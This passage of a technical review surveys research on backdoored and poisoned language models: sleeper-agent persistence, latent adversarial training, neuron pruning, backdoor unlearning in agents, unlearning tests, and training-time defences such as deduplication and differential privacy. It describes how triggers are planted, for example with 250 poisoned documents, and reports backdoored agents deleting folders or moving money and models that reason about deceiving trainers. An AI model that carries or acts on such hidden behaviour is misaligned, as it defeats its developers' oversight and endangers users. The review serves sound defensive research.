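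Hubinger and colleagues tried all three on the models in *Sleeper Agents*, and none reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger, so they misbehaved less often on prompts that only resembled it. A tester who tried only such prompts would wrongly conclude that the training had worked. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Li and colleagues note in their summary of the study that the backdoors persisted even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

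If no training prompt contains the trigger, the developer sees only normal answers, which are already good, so training does little to change the triggered ones. Adversarial training on prompts that resemble the trigger but don't match it makes this worse, because the model can avoid penalties by restricting the bad behaviour to the exact trigger.

### Latent adversarial training

The developer may be able to reach the triggered behaviour without the trigger. If a trigger works by moving the model's internal state in some direction, the developer can search for that movement directly and train the model to behave well despite it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe this procedure:

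1. The software runs the model on a prompt and adds a change, δ, to the internal states of the prompt's tokens at four layers.
2. It adjusts δ to make a harmful answer as probable as possible, while keeping δ below a set size.
3. It holds δ fixed and adjusts the model's weights to make a safe answer more probable.
4. It repeats this with other prompts, alternating with ordinary training that preserves the model's usefulness.

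The second step minimises L(ỹ | x, δ, θ) over δ, the change to the internal state, and the third minimises L(y | x, δ, θ) over the weights θ, where ỹ is the harmful answer and y is the safe one. Adversarial training on prompts works the same way but can search only among strings, whereas δ can take any value within the size limit, including some that no prompt would produce.

The researchers tested the method on five models from an earlier study, each of which gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. They assumed the defender knows roughly what the hidden behaviour is but not the phrase. They trained each model once with direct preference optimisation (DPO) alone and once with DPO plus latent adversarial training. DPO teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table covers three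 of the five triggers.

| Trigger | Score with trigger, before training | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and latent training | Without trigger, after DPO and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

All three models still gave unsafe answers to triggered prompts after DPO alone, which made one of the other two backdoors stronger. Latent adversarial training raised the scores much more and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. However, the last two columns should be equal if the trigger no longer has any effect, and they differ by almost four points for "ILoveAppleJuice".

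Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but their experiments don't establish this because they did not use Hubinger's models and all five triggers were fixed phrases. The models they tested also had fewer than ten billion weights. The researchers found the method hard to configure, and its results depended on the layers, the data and the size limit.

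### Critical-neuron pruning

DeCNIP (July 2026), a pruning method from Li and colleagues, looks for a substitute trigger and then weakens the neurons that respond to it. The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, as in Li and colleagues' tests of trigger fragments.

1. Starting from the string "!!!", the software replaces tokens to make the model's output for harmful questions resemble its output for harmless ones.
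2. It keeps the strings that produce harmful answers often enough.
3. It measures each neuron's average activation on harmful questions with these strings, and on harmful and harmless questions without them.
4. It marks neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign when the strings are present.
5. It multiplies the weights of the marked neurons by a small factor.

For Llama 2 7B Chat, a rise counts as sharp if it is more than 1 and more than 25%. For example, a neuron that averages 2.0 on normal questions and 3.5 on questions with the string would meet both conditions. On average, the method marked only 0.1% of a model's neurons.

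The researchers tested each model with four kinds of backdoor on 712 harmful questions. The table gives average attack success rates with the attacker's original triggers and compares pruning with fine-tuning on a published set of safety examples.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | Critical-neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 82.4% | 54.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.2% |
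| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 67.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |

Pruning cut the average attack success rate across the five models from 65% to 2.5%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. On the larger Llama 2 70B Chat, it cut the rate from 57% to 7%. But simple safety fine-tuning did nearly as well on three of the five smaller models, so the results of *Sleeper Agents* don't mean that such training always fails. These backdoors may be easier to remove because safety examples contain the same kind of harmful question that the backdoor makes the model answer, though without the trigger.

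The strings that DeCNIP found worked about as well as the real triggers, but most were gibberish that didn't resemble them. Li and colleagues modelled their search on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an existing method for finding jailbreak strings. Such strings can also work on clean models, so DeCNIP's strings may be jailbreaks too. Pruning the neurons that respond to them still disabled the original triggers, which suggests the strings and triggers bypass refusals in a similar way. If so, the method may not work on backdoors that insert a company's name or flawed code, since these don't depend on bypassing a refusal.

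Two settings would also cause difficulties in practice. The researchers kept only strings that reached at least 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure. They give the factor in the last step as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. The choice matters because the models' general abilities collapsed at very small values, while the backdoors started to return above 0.1.

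### Removing one backdoor and weakening others

A developer who knows one trigger can train the model to ignore it, and this sometimes disables other backdoors. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (June 2026) studied this effect with eight backdoors in each of six models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The backdoors switched the text to French, German, upper case or lower case, made it positive or negative, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

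To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on web texts and inserted the trigger into 1% of them without changing the text that followed. The model learned to continue as if the trigger were not there. This took only 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens. A control model received the same training without triggers, and its backdoors remained fully active, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results.

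In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The effect was mostly mutual, since removing a language backdoor also weakened the case backdoors. Removing "BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. Removing backdoors from the other groups had the least effect on the two fixed-sentence backdoors, whose average success rates stayed close to 100%.

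The Gaperon models provide a more realistic test because their developers planted the French and German triggers during pretraining. The researchers added the other six later. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and removing the newly planted lower-case backdoor reduced the success of the two older ones. Bouger and colleagues therefore propose that a defender might plant a backdoor in a suspect model and then remove it, in the hope of disabling an unknown one.

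To find out when this works, they measured how far each removal shifts the model's internal states. For every attention head and MLP ℓ, they calculated the average distance between its output before and after the removal, on prompts containing one particular trigger. If dᵢ(ℓ) and dⱼ(ℓ) are the distances for two removals, their measure is

CASD = Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|,

where the sum runs over all components. A low value means that removing some other backdoor has changed the model about as much, and in the same places, as removing the target itself. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between this value and the target's remaining success rate was about 0.9. The success rate typically stayed high until the value passed a threshold and then dropped sharply.

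This correlation may arise partly because CASD measures whether the removal succeeded, rather than explaining why. Once a trigger stops working, the model's states on triggered prompts are likely to resemble those of a model with that backdoor removed directly. A defender also can't use CASD to choose which backdoor to plant, because calculating it requires prompts with the unknown trigger.

Another reason for caution is that all eight triggers consisted of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore such sequences in general. When the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the emoji backdoor still noticeably affected the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. They also point out that an attacker could design a backdoor to avoid this kind of transfer.

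The removals did little harm. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.8% after the control training and between 62.1% and 62.7% after the eight removals. Planting the backdoors did more harm to some models. It lowered the score of Qwen3 8B from 74.7% to 70.0%, which the researchers attribute to the additional training on web text.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding and then removing a known backdoor weakens unknown ones that make a model answer harmful requests. They trained the model to answer 200 harmful requests containing the trigger "BadMagic", then trained it to refuse harmful requests with that trigger. This substantially reduced the success of unknown backdoors, including some triggered by Shakespearean style or a sentence structure.

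Their explanation is that different triggers for the same behaviour change the model's internal state in similar ways. For each prompt, they subtracted the state without the trigger from the state with it. They then averaged these differences for each trigger and compared the averages between pairs of triggers. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8–1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6–0.8 for some pairs of different types. Some of this similarity may arise only because the model is about to write similar answers. The method also requires the defender to know the attacker's aim, since a dummy backdoor for harmful answers may have little in common with one for insecure code.

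### Decontaminating agents

Planting a second backdoor can have unwanted effects in an agent that handles files or money. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, August 2026) reports 115 experiments with versions of Qwen3 8B. The original backdoors made the agent take an action, such as deleting a folder or transferring money, whenever it met a trigger, for example a particular city, a range of internet addresses or a request in Arabic. Before any defence was applied, the backdoors worked almost every time.

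The researchers first planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and action. This step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The original survived intact in 15 experiments and partly in 10. In another 19, its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. These figures fit a total of about 100 experiments better than 115. A defender who uses this method should choose a harmless action for the second backdoor, because the attacker's trigger may activate it.

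The researchers then trained the second backdoor away in one of two ways. They taught some models to carry on with the user's task as if the trigger were absent, and others to say they had noticed the trigger and decline the planted action. Afterwards, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 models trained the first way and in 14 of 18 trained the second way. These figures reflect both steps together, since the first step had already erased many of the backdoors. Training agents to ignore the trigger lowered their success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B completed only 50% to 69% of these tasks, depending on the kind.

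An attacker can make the first step less effective by planting several backdoors together. When models contained two to four, adding a new backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 original ones (36%). But training the new one away then brought the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a further test, the researchers assumed the defender had discovered one of the attacker's triggers. Removing that backdoor directly also cleared 52 of 60 others in the same models. This was least effective when the discovered trigger was the one based on internet addresses.

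These backdoors were easier to study than real ones would be. The researchers had trained each model to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting, so they could measure recognition of the trigger separately from the harmful action. Triggers of the same type shared a phrase, which may be why an original backdoor never survived intact when the second backdoor was of the same type.

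The researchers also examined which words the internal states at each layer made more probable in one repaired model. The model behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words related to the backdoor were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers. The training had stopped the backdoor behaviour without removing every internal sign that the model detected the trigger.

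### How to test a removal

Testing whether a removal worked should begin with the same kinds of varied prompts used to test a filter's recall, since the model may have learned to ignore only the form that the developer used in training. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, found that existing tests often don't try to force the model to reveal the removed information. They added such attempts to WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge.

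The next test is whether the removed knowledge returns after a small amount of retraining. Sheshadri and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from Zephyr-7B, which lowered its score on the WMDP biology questions from 62.5% to 37.4%, where guessing would give 25%. They then trained the model up to 20 times on the same two texts from the removed material, and its score rose to 63.0%. Two texts can't teach a model the answers to a whole exam, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Adding latent adversarial training lowered the scores to 26.9% after unlearning and 55.4% after retraining, but the removal was still far from permanent.

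Retraining on other material can also bring back memorised text, as when fine-tuning on Murakami's novels revived passages from other authors' books. A developer who plans to let customers fine-tune a model should therefore repeat the extraction tests after some typical fine-tuning. When testing whether retraining revives a backdoor, the tester should leave out examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's output, because they may plant the backdoor again.

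One overall score is not enough to measure general ability. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, a programming test revealed the damage from gradient ascent, but a test of general knowledge might not have. Damage is also likely to be greatest on topics close to the removed material, so Diamant and colleagues test the model on harmless questions that are similar in meaning. For example, a model that has had dangerous biology removed should still be able to explain how vaccines work. Reading some of the outputs also helps, because Huang and colleagues' pruned model got a good removal score partly by repeating itself.

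The best standard of comparison is a model that never had the text or behaviour. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) uses such a model to measure what it calls privacy leakage. A classifier tries to tell the removed texts from similar texts that were never in the training data, and AUC measures how well it succeeds. Then

PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained.

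If the AUC is 0.50 for the retrained model and 0.65 for the unlearned one, PrivLeak is 0.30, and the removed texts can still be distinguished from unseen text. A value of −0.30 is also bad, because the unlearned model still treats these texts differently from text it has never seen. Gradient ascent can easily cause this by making a passage less probable than it would be in a model that had never seen it.

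*REMIND* (2025) looks for such traces without a retrained model. It makes small changes to a text and records how much the loss varies. The loss varied less around unlearned texts than around texts that the model had retained or that were unrelated to the removal. Someone who suspects that a developer has removed a particular document might therefore be able to confirm the removal, even if the model no longer reproduces any of the document.

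Few developers can afford to retrain a large model just for comparison. They can instead fine-tune a copy of the model on invented documents, use the method they want to test to remove them, and compare the result with the original model. This measures how well the method removes recently learned text, which may be easier to remove than text from pretraining. Backdoor removal is simpler to check if the trigger is known, because developers can compare the model's answers with and without the trigger.

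Retraining a model from scratch without a text doesn't protect that text if the old version is still available. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu (2025) used the differences between the two versions to guide extraction of the removed data, which doubled the success rate in some cases. A company that hosts its own model can delete the old weights, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

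## Preventing memorisation and backdoors during training

Keeping passwords, articles and backdoors out of the weights is safer than removing them later, and a training team can start when it assembles the data.

### Removing duplicates

Each time a passage appears in training, the weights move slightly towards its exact wording. Training on other text undoes part of this change, but repeating the passage has a lasting effect. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation increases with the number of copies, a relationship that *Merlin* (2026), a paper about duplicate text in prompts, describes as log-linear. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore adds about as much memorisation as going from 100 to 1,000.

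Web data contains many duplicates. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites up to 19.4% exact duplicates and 13.6% near-duplicates in four common datasets. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) compares three models with 1.5 billion weights each. One was trained on the complete web collection C4, one on a version without near-duplicate documents, and one on a version without repeated strings of 50 tokens. When generating text without a prompt, the second and third models produced about a tenth as much memorised text as the first.

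Carlini and colleagues tested the same three models with prefixes and found that deduplication reduced memorisation of sequences that had occurred up to about 100 times in the original data. It didn't help with sequences that had occurred more often, perhaps because the filters had missed some near-duplicates. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Pythia models trained on deduplicated data memorised only slightly less than those trained on the original data. The models trained on deduplicated data went through it one and a half times, which brought back some of the repetition.

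Near-duplicates easily escape exact matching. If a company sends out a form letter with a different name or date every 40 tokens, no two copies share 50 tokens in a row, so a filter that looks for runs of that length finds nothing. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) measures how much such copies contribute to memorisation. The researchers planted exact or altered copies of a sequence in the training data, then tested how well they could tell that the model had seen it. The AUC was 0.59 for a single copy and 0.90 for ten exact copies, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For ten versions that differed in four tokens it was 0.87, and for ten that differed in about a third of their tokens it was still 0.68.

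A looser definition of a duplicate would catch more of these versions but also discard useful text. Any threshold will miss some near-duplicates, and *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found such pairs in the deduplicated C4. The study also compared models trained with and without a given text, and found that deduplication hardly affected the texts whose inclusion made the most difference. A model can memorise a text because it is unusual, even if it occurs only once.

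Deduplication might make some text easier to extract. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) found that distinctive texts were among the easiest to extract from a fine-tuned GPT-2, and they warn that removing near-duplicates could make the remaining copy more distinctive. They did not compare models trained with and without deduplication, so their warning justifies measuring extraction after deduplicating, but not keeping duplicates.

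Redacting secrets can also backfire if the team does it inconsistently. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports experiments with secret codes planted in fine-tuning data. It measures exposure, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible codes minus the base-2 logarithm of the true code's rank in the model's predictions. When the input included the code, median exposure for GPT-OSS-20B stayed below 1.2 after 64 appearances, because the model could copy the code without memorising it. When the researchers hid the code in the input but left it in the answer, exposure reached 13.29 after 16 appearances, the maximum for a code ranked first among 10,000. A team that redacts customer numbers should therefore remove them from both the prompts and the answers.

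### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The simplest precaution during training is to stop early. *TRAP* (2026) compares models at their lowest loss on held-out text with models trained for longer, and finds that most memorisation of sensitive passages happens after that point. Early stopping is useful in fine-tuning, where a model may go through a small dataset many times. It is less useful in pretraining, where the loss on new text usually keeps falling.

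A team can also change the loss itself. The goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, ignores some tokens:

L = −(1/K) Σ gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here gᵢ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for a kept token, and K is the number of kept tokens. The procedure drops one token in k on average.

Suppose the training data contains "The spare key is under the blue pot", and the procedure drops "blue" from the loss. The model still receives "blue" as input and learns that "pot" follows it, but it never learns to write "blue" after "The spare key is under the". It may therefore continue that phrase with another word, such as "mat".

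The choice of dropped tokens has to look random but stay the same whenever the passage appears. If the dropped tokens differed between copies, the model would eventually learn them all. A hash of the preceding h tokens therefore determines whether to drop the next one. This protects exact copies better than near-duplicates, because changing a word can change which of the next h tokens are dropped, and the model may then learn from one version a token that was dropped from the other.

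*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the method by repeatedly showing models long passages from Project Gutenberg books. Copying was measured with Rouge-L, a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the original appears in the right order. After 128 exposures, an ordinary model with eight billion weights scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with the goldfish loss at k = 50, which drops 2% of tokens, stayed below 0.4. Performance on standard tasks was about the same. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, recommends the same k, with h = 50.

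At larger scale, *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested models with 70 and 405 billion weights, using k = 2. Exact copying fell to about the level for text the models had not been shown in the experiment, though it rose slightly in the largest model, probably because that model had learned the dropped tokens from Wikipedia in its original pretraining.

Dropping few tokens gives short secrets little protection. With k = 50, a four-token phone number has a 0.98⁴, or 92%, chance of losing no tokens. Even a 50-token passage has a 36% chance of losing none. A smaller k protects more text, but *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) found that it also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) proposes keeping every token in the loss but giving common, uninformative ones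 less weight.

The goldfish loss can also be used in fine-tuning, where the data often contains duplicates. In tests on Llama 3.2 3B, *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that the loss reduced memorisation more when combined with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

### Confining memorisation to removable neurons

Dropping tokens keeps a model from learning part of a passage. A team could instead let the model memorise the passage in neurons that the team can delete afterwards. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried a design in which repeated text changes only one group of neurons and all other text changes only the rest. The model learned general language more slowly, because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated text. Deleting the first group also damaged the model, because the two groups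 had come to depend on each other.

In their second design, MemSinks, all text trains a shared group containing 70% of the neurons in each MLP. The other 30% form a pool. Each document has an identifier that switches on a fixed selection of the pool, so every copy of a document uses the same additional neurons. Training on other documents rarely changes those neurons, so they retain the document's exact wording, but it partly erases that wording from the shared neurons between copies. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

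Ghosal and colleagues tested MemSinks on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, using web text and a few repeated children's stories. Deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between the repeated stories and new ones. The models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models, and at least as well as models that had seen each story only once. MemSinks thus kept the benefit of repetition, which deduplication loses.

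Deduplication is still necessary, however, because the team has to recognise copies to give them the same identifier. The method still worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but much less well at 50%. The researchers measured loss and did not try to extract the stories, so a user might still be able to recover text from a model after its pool is removed.

The removable part also has to be large enough. *LACUNA* (2026) allowed only some of a model's weights to learn invented personal data. Models with one and seven billion weights memorised the data reliably when 5% of the weights could change, but not when only 1% or 2% could.

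Similar designs aim to remove whole subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that lets text on a dangerous subject change only designated weights, and trains the model to work without those weights on all other text. Knowledge that a model already has is harder to move into a designated part of the model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with hazardous biology. After the researchers deleted the designated part, but before a final clean-up step, the model still answered 64.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing.

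### Differential privacy

None of these methods guarantees that a particular record has little effect on the model. Differential privacy does. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of models it might produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such D, D′ and S. The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1, the probability can grow by a factor of at most 1.1, apart from δ. With ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit at all.

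The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training step:

1. The software computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, so that no example can move the weights very far.
3. It averages the gradients, adds random noise and updates the weights.

As *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains, computing the gradients separately takes much more memory and time than ordinary training. The noise also makes the model less accurate.

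*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private version of Gemma that Google published that year. Anyone relying on such a model needs to know its ε and δ and what counts as one record. If a record is one email and a password appears in 20 emails, the guarantee for the password is much weaker. With ε = 0.5, and ignoring δ, one email can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most about 1.6, but all 20 together can change it by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Deduplication is therefore still useful in private training.

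Even a small ε doesn't directly limit extraction. Liu, Evans and Xiong point out that differential privacy compares a model trained on a text with one that was not, whereas a publisher cares how likely the model is to output the text at all. If p₀ is the chance of producing the text without having trained on it, the chance afterwards is at most

p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ.

For ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the probability of a random password can rise from p₀ = one in a million to only about seven in a million, while that of a famous sentence can rise from p₀ = 30% to 76%. So the guarantee is much more useful for secrets than for well-known copyrighted text.

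The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails with several values of ε. Private training reduced the share of text that an attacker could extract, but lowering ε further brought only modest gains, especially for ten-token sequences. Other measures did more in their tests on a larger model, with books as the protected text. They assumed an attacker who knows the text and can choose the best sampling settings, and counted passages that would take at most 2³² (about four billion) attempts to extract. Instruction training combined with ParaPO, a later training stage that discourages verbatim copying, reduced the share of such passages from 20% to 0.4%. Limiting the token probabilities available through the API reduced it to 0.03%.

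*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) protects fine-tuned models without noisy training. The method combines the predictions of two models fine-tuned on different data, since a private record in only one dataset should stand out in only one model. In an example with ten possible tokens, one model gives a memorised token a probability of 91% and the other gives it 10%. Taking the lower probability for each token and rescaling still gives the memorised token 53%. Segal and colleagues first divide each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, which reduces the result to 15%. They also replace most of the fine-tuned predictions with those of the base model. They report strong protection with no visible loss of quality and prove, under certain assumptions, a bound on what an attacker can learn.

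### Poisoning that exposes another person's secret

A poisoned example can make a model memorise somebody else's data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who knows a record's format, but not the secret in it, can make wrong values less likely during training, so that the true value stands out. Without private training, the attack made most of the targeted secrets easy to extract.

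DP-SGD stopped the models from writing out the secret. The researchers then measured the loss on many possible values of the secret and ranked them by how sharply the loss rose when a few digits were changed. They conclude that this attack gets around differential privacy at settings that keep the model useful. Their results for one secret in GPT-2 Small don't support such a strong conclusion.

| ε | Noise setting | Validation loss | Rank of the true secret |
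|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 4.81 | In the top 100 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 4.01 | In the top 100 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 3.76 | In the top 50 |
| Infinite | 0.01 | 3.20 | In the top 5 |
| Infinite | 0.001 | 1.90 | First |
| Infinite | 0.0001 | 0.71 | First |

The secret ranked first only when ε was infinite, that is, when training gave no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the secret's score was below the average for the wrong values, so a place in the top 100 is weak evidence of a leak. The model was also nearly useless at that setting. Its loss of 4.81 is equivalent to choosing among about 120 equally likely tokens, compared with two at a loss of 0.71. The loss was almost as high without poisoning, so the noise must have caused it.

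The experiment shows that a little noise without a meaningful ε is not enough. It also assumed a powerful attacker who could change the training objective and later obtain the loss for any chosen text. A service that returns only generated text would not provide those losses.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a huge training set dilutes the effect of a few poisoned documents. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more data. The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger.

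The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same share of tokens at every size, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model.

In other tests, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. These tests covered a backdoor that switches English text to German and another that makes fine-tuned models answer harmful requests. For the second, increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data only, the language backdoor slowly weakened, but the rate varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether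 backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

A filter should be judged by how many poisoned documents it misses. If an attacker plants 1,000, a filter with 75% recall misses 250, which is enough to implant a backdoor. If the attacker plants 10,000, recall must exceed 97.5% for the filter to miss fewer than 250.

Precision matters less when filtering training data than when filtering prompts, because discarding a harmless web page inconveniences no user. The largest dataset would contain about 155 million documents if all of them were as long as the poisoned ones. A filter that wrongly discarded 0.1% of these would remove 155,000 harmless documents to catch at most 250 poisoned ones, but losing them would hardly affect the model.

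Recognising poisoned data is the harder problem. A page that turns into gibberish looks suspicious, but one that switches to German may be legitimate. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that teaches a model to give a certain response to a certain prompt, even though neither appears in the training data.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding clean training data can activate a backdoor. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 answers that consisted only of numbers, so the data contained no German words. The same model without the German instruction produced clean lists for users with other names or no name.

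A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%, so longer training was not the cause. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4%.

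The effect depends on the proportion of poisoned to clean lists. In a fixed set of 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all or none were. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. The backdoor weakened again when the poisoned lists were so diluted that a training batch contained fewer than one on average.

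Clarke and colleagues also found the effect when the poison did not come from a specially instructed model. In one experiment, Michael asked for a bird in the poisoned examples and received an obsolete name from an 1838 book, while other users in the clean examples received names from the same book that are still in use. After training on 600 poisoned examples, Qwen answered Michael's general questions like a 19th-century person 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers found it lenient, so the increase is more reliable than the exact rates.

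A third experiment used reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the stated grading rule without doing the task properly. The poisoned examples had a system prompt that openly asked for this, a technique meant to keep the behaviour from spreading to other prompts. After training on these examples alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of a training set of the same size was poisoned, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary one. These are the highest rates during training, averaged over three runs. The effect was much smaller than in the other experiments.

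The researchers explain the effect with a regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly links German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and an ordinary question to the model doesn't contain that task. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the hidden behaviour that appears is

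L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)].

The value q is 1 when the clean task matches the poisoned one and 0 when it is unrelated. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives these results.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match (q) | Predicted share |
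|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

The formula also fits tests with other clean data. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the rate of German answers fell to zero. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instructions still had some effect, with a rate of 9.7%, while mathematics problems had none. Removing the names from all the number lists also reduced German answers to zero.

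But the formula doesn't explain why a very large amount of poison can work alone, as 50,000 lists did in Gemma 3 4B. The experiments on language models were also limited to fine-tuning two small models, mostly with LoRA, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in larger models.

A training team can't establish that a purchased dataset is safe by inspecting it or by training a test model on it alone. The 5,000 number lists would pass both checks. The team has to train a test model on the mixture it plans to use, and repeat the test if it changes the proportions or adds a similar dataset. The test prompts should include the features that distinguish each source, such as names, templates or system prompts, because any of these could become the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising these features before mixing the data, but they have not yet tested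 whether this prevents the backdoor.
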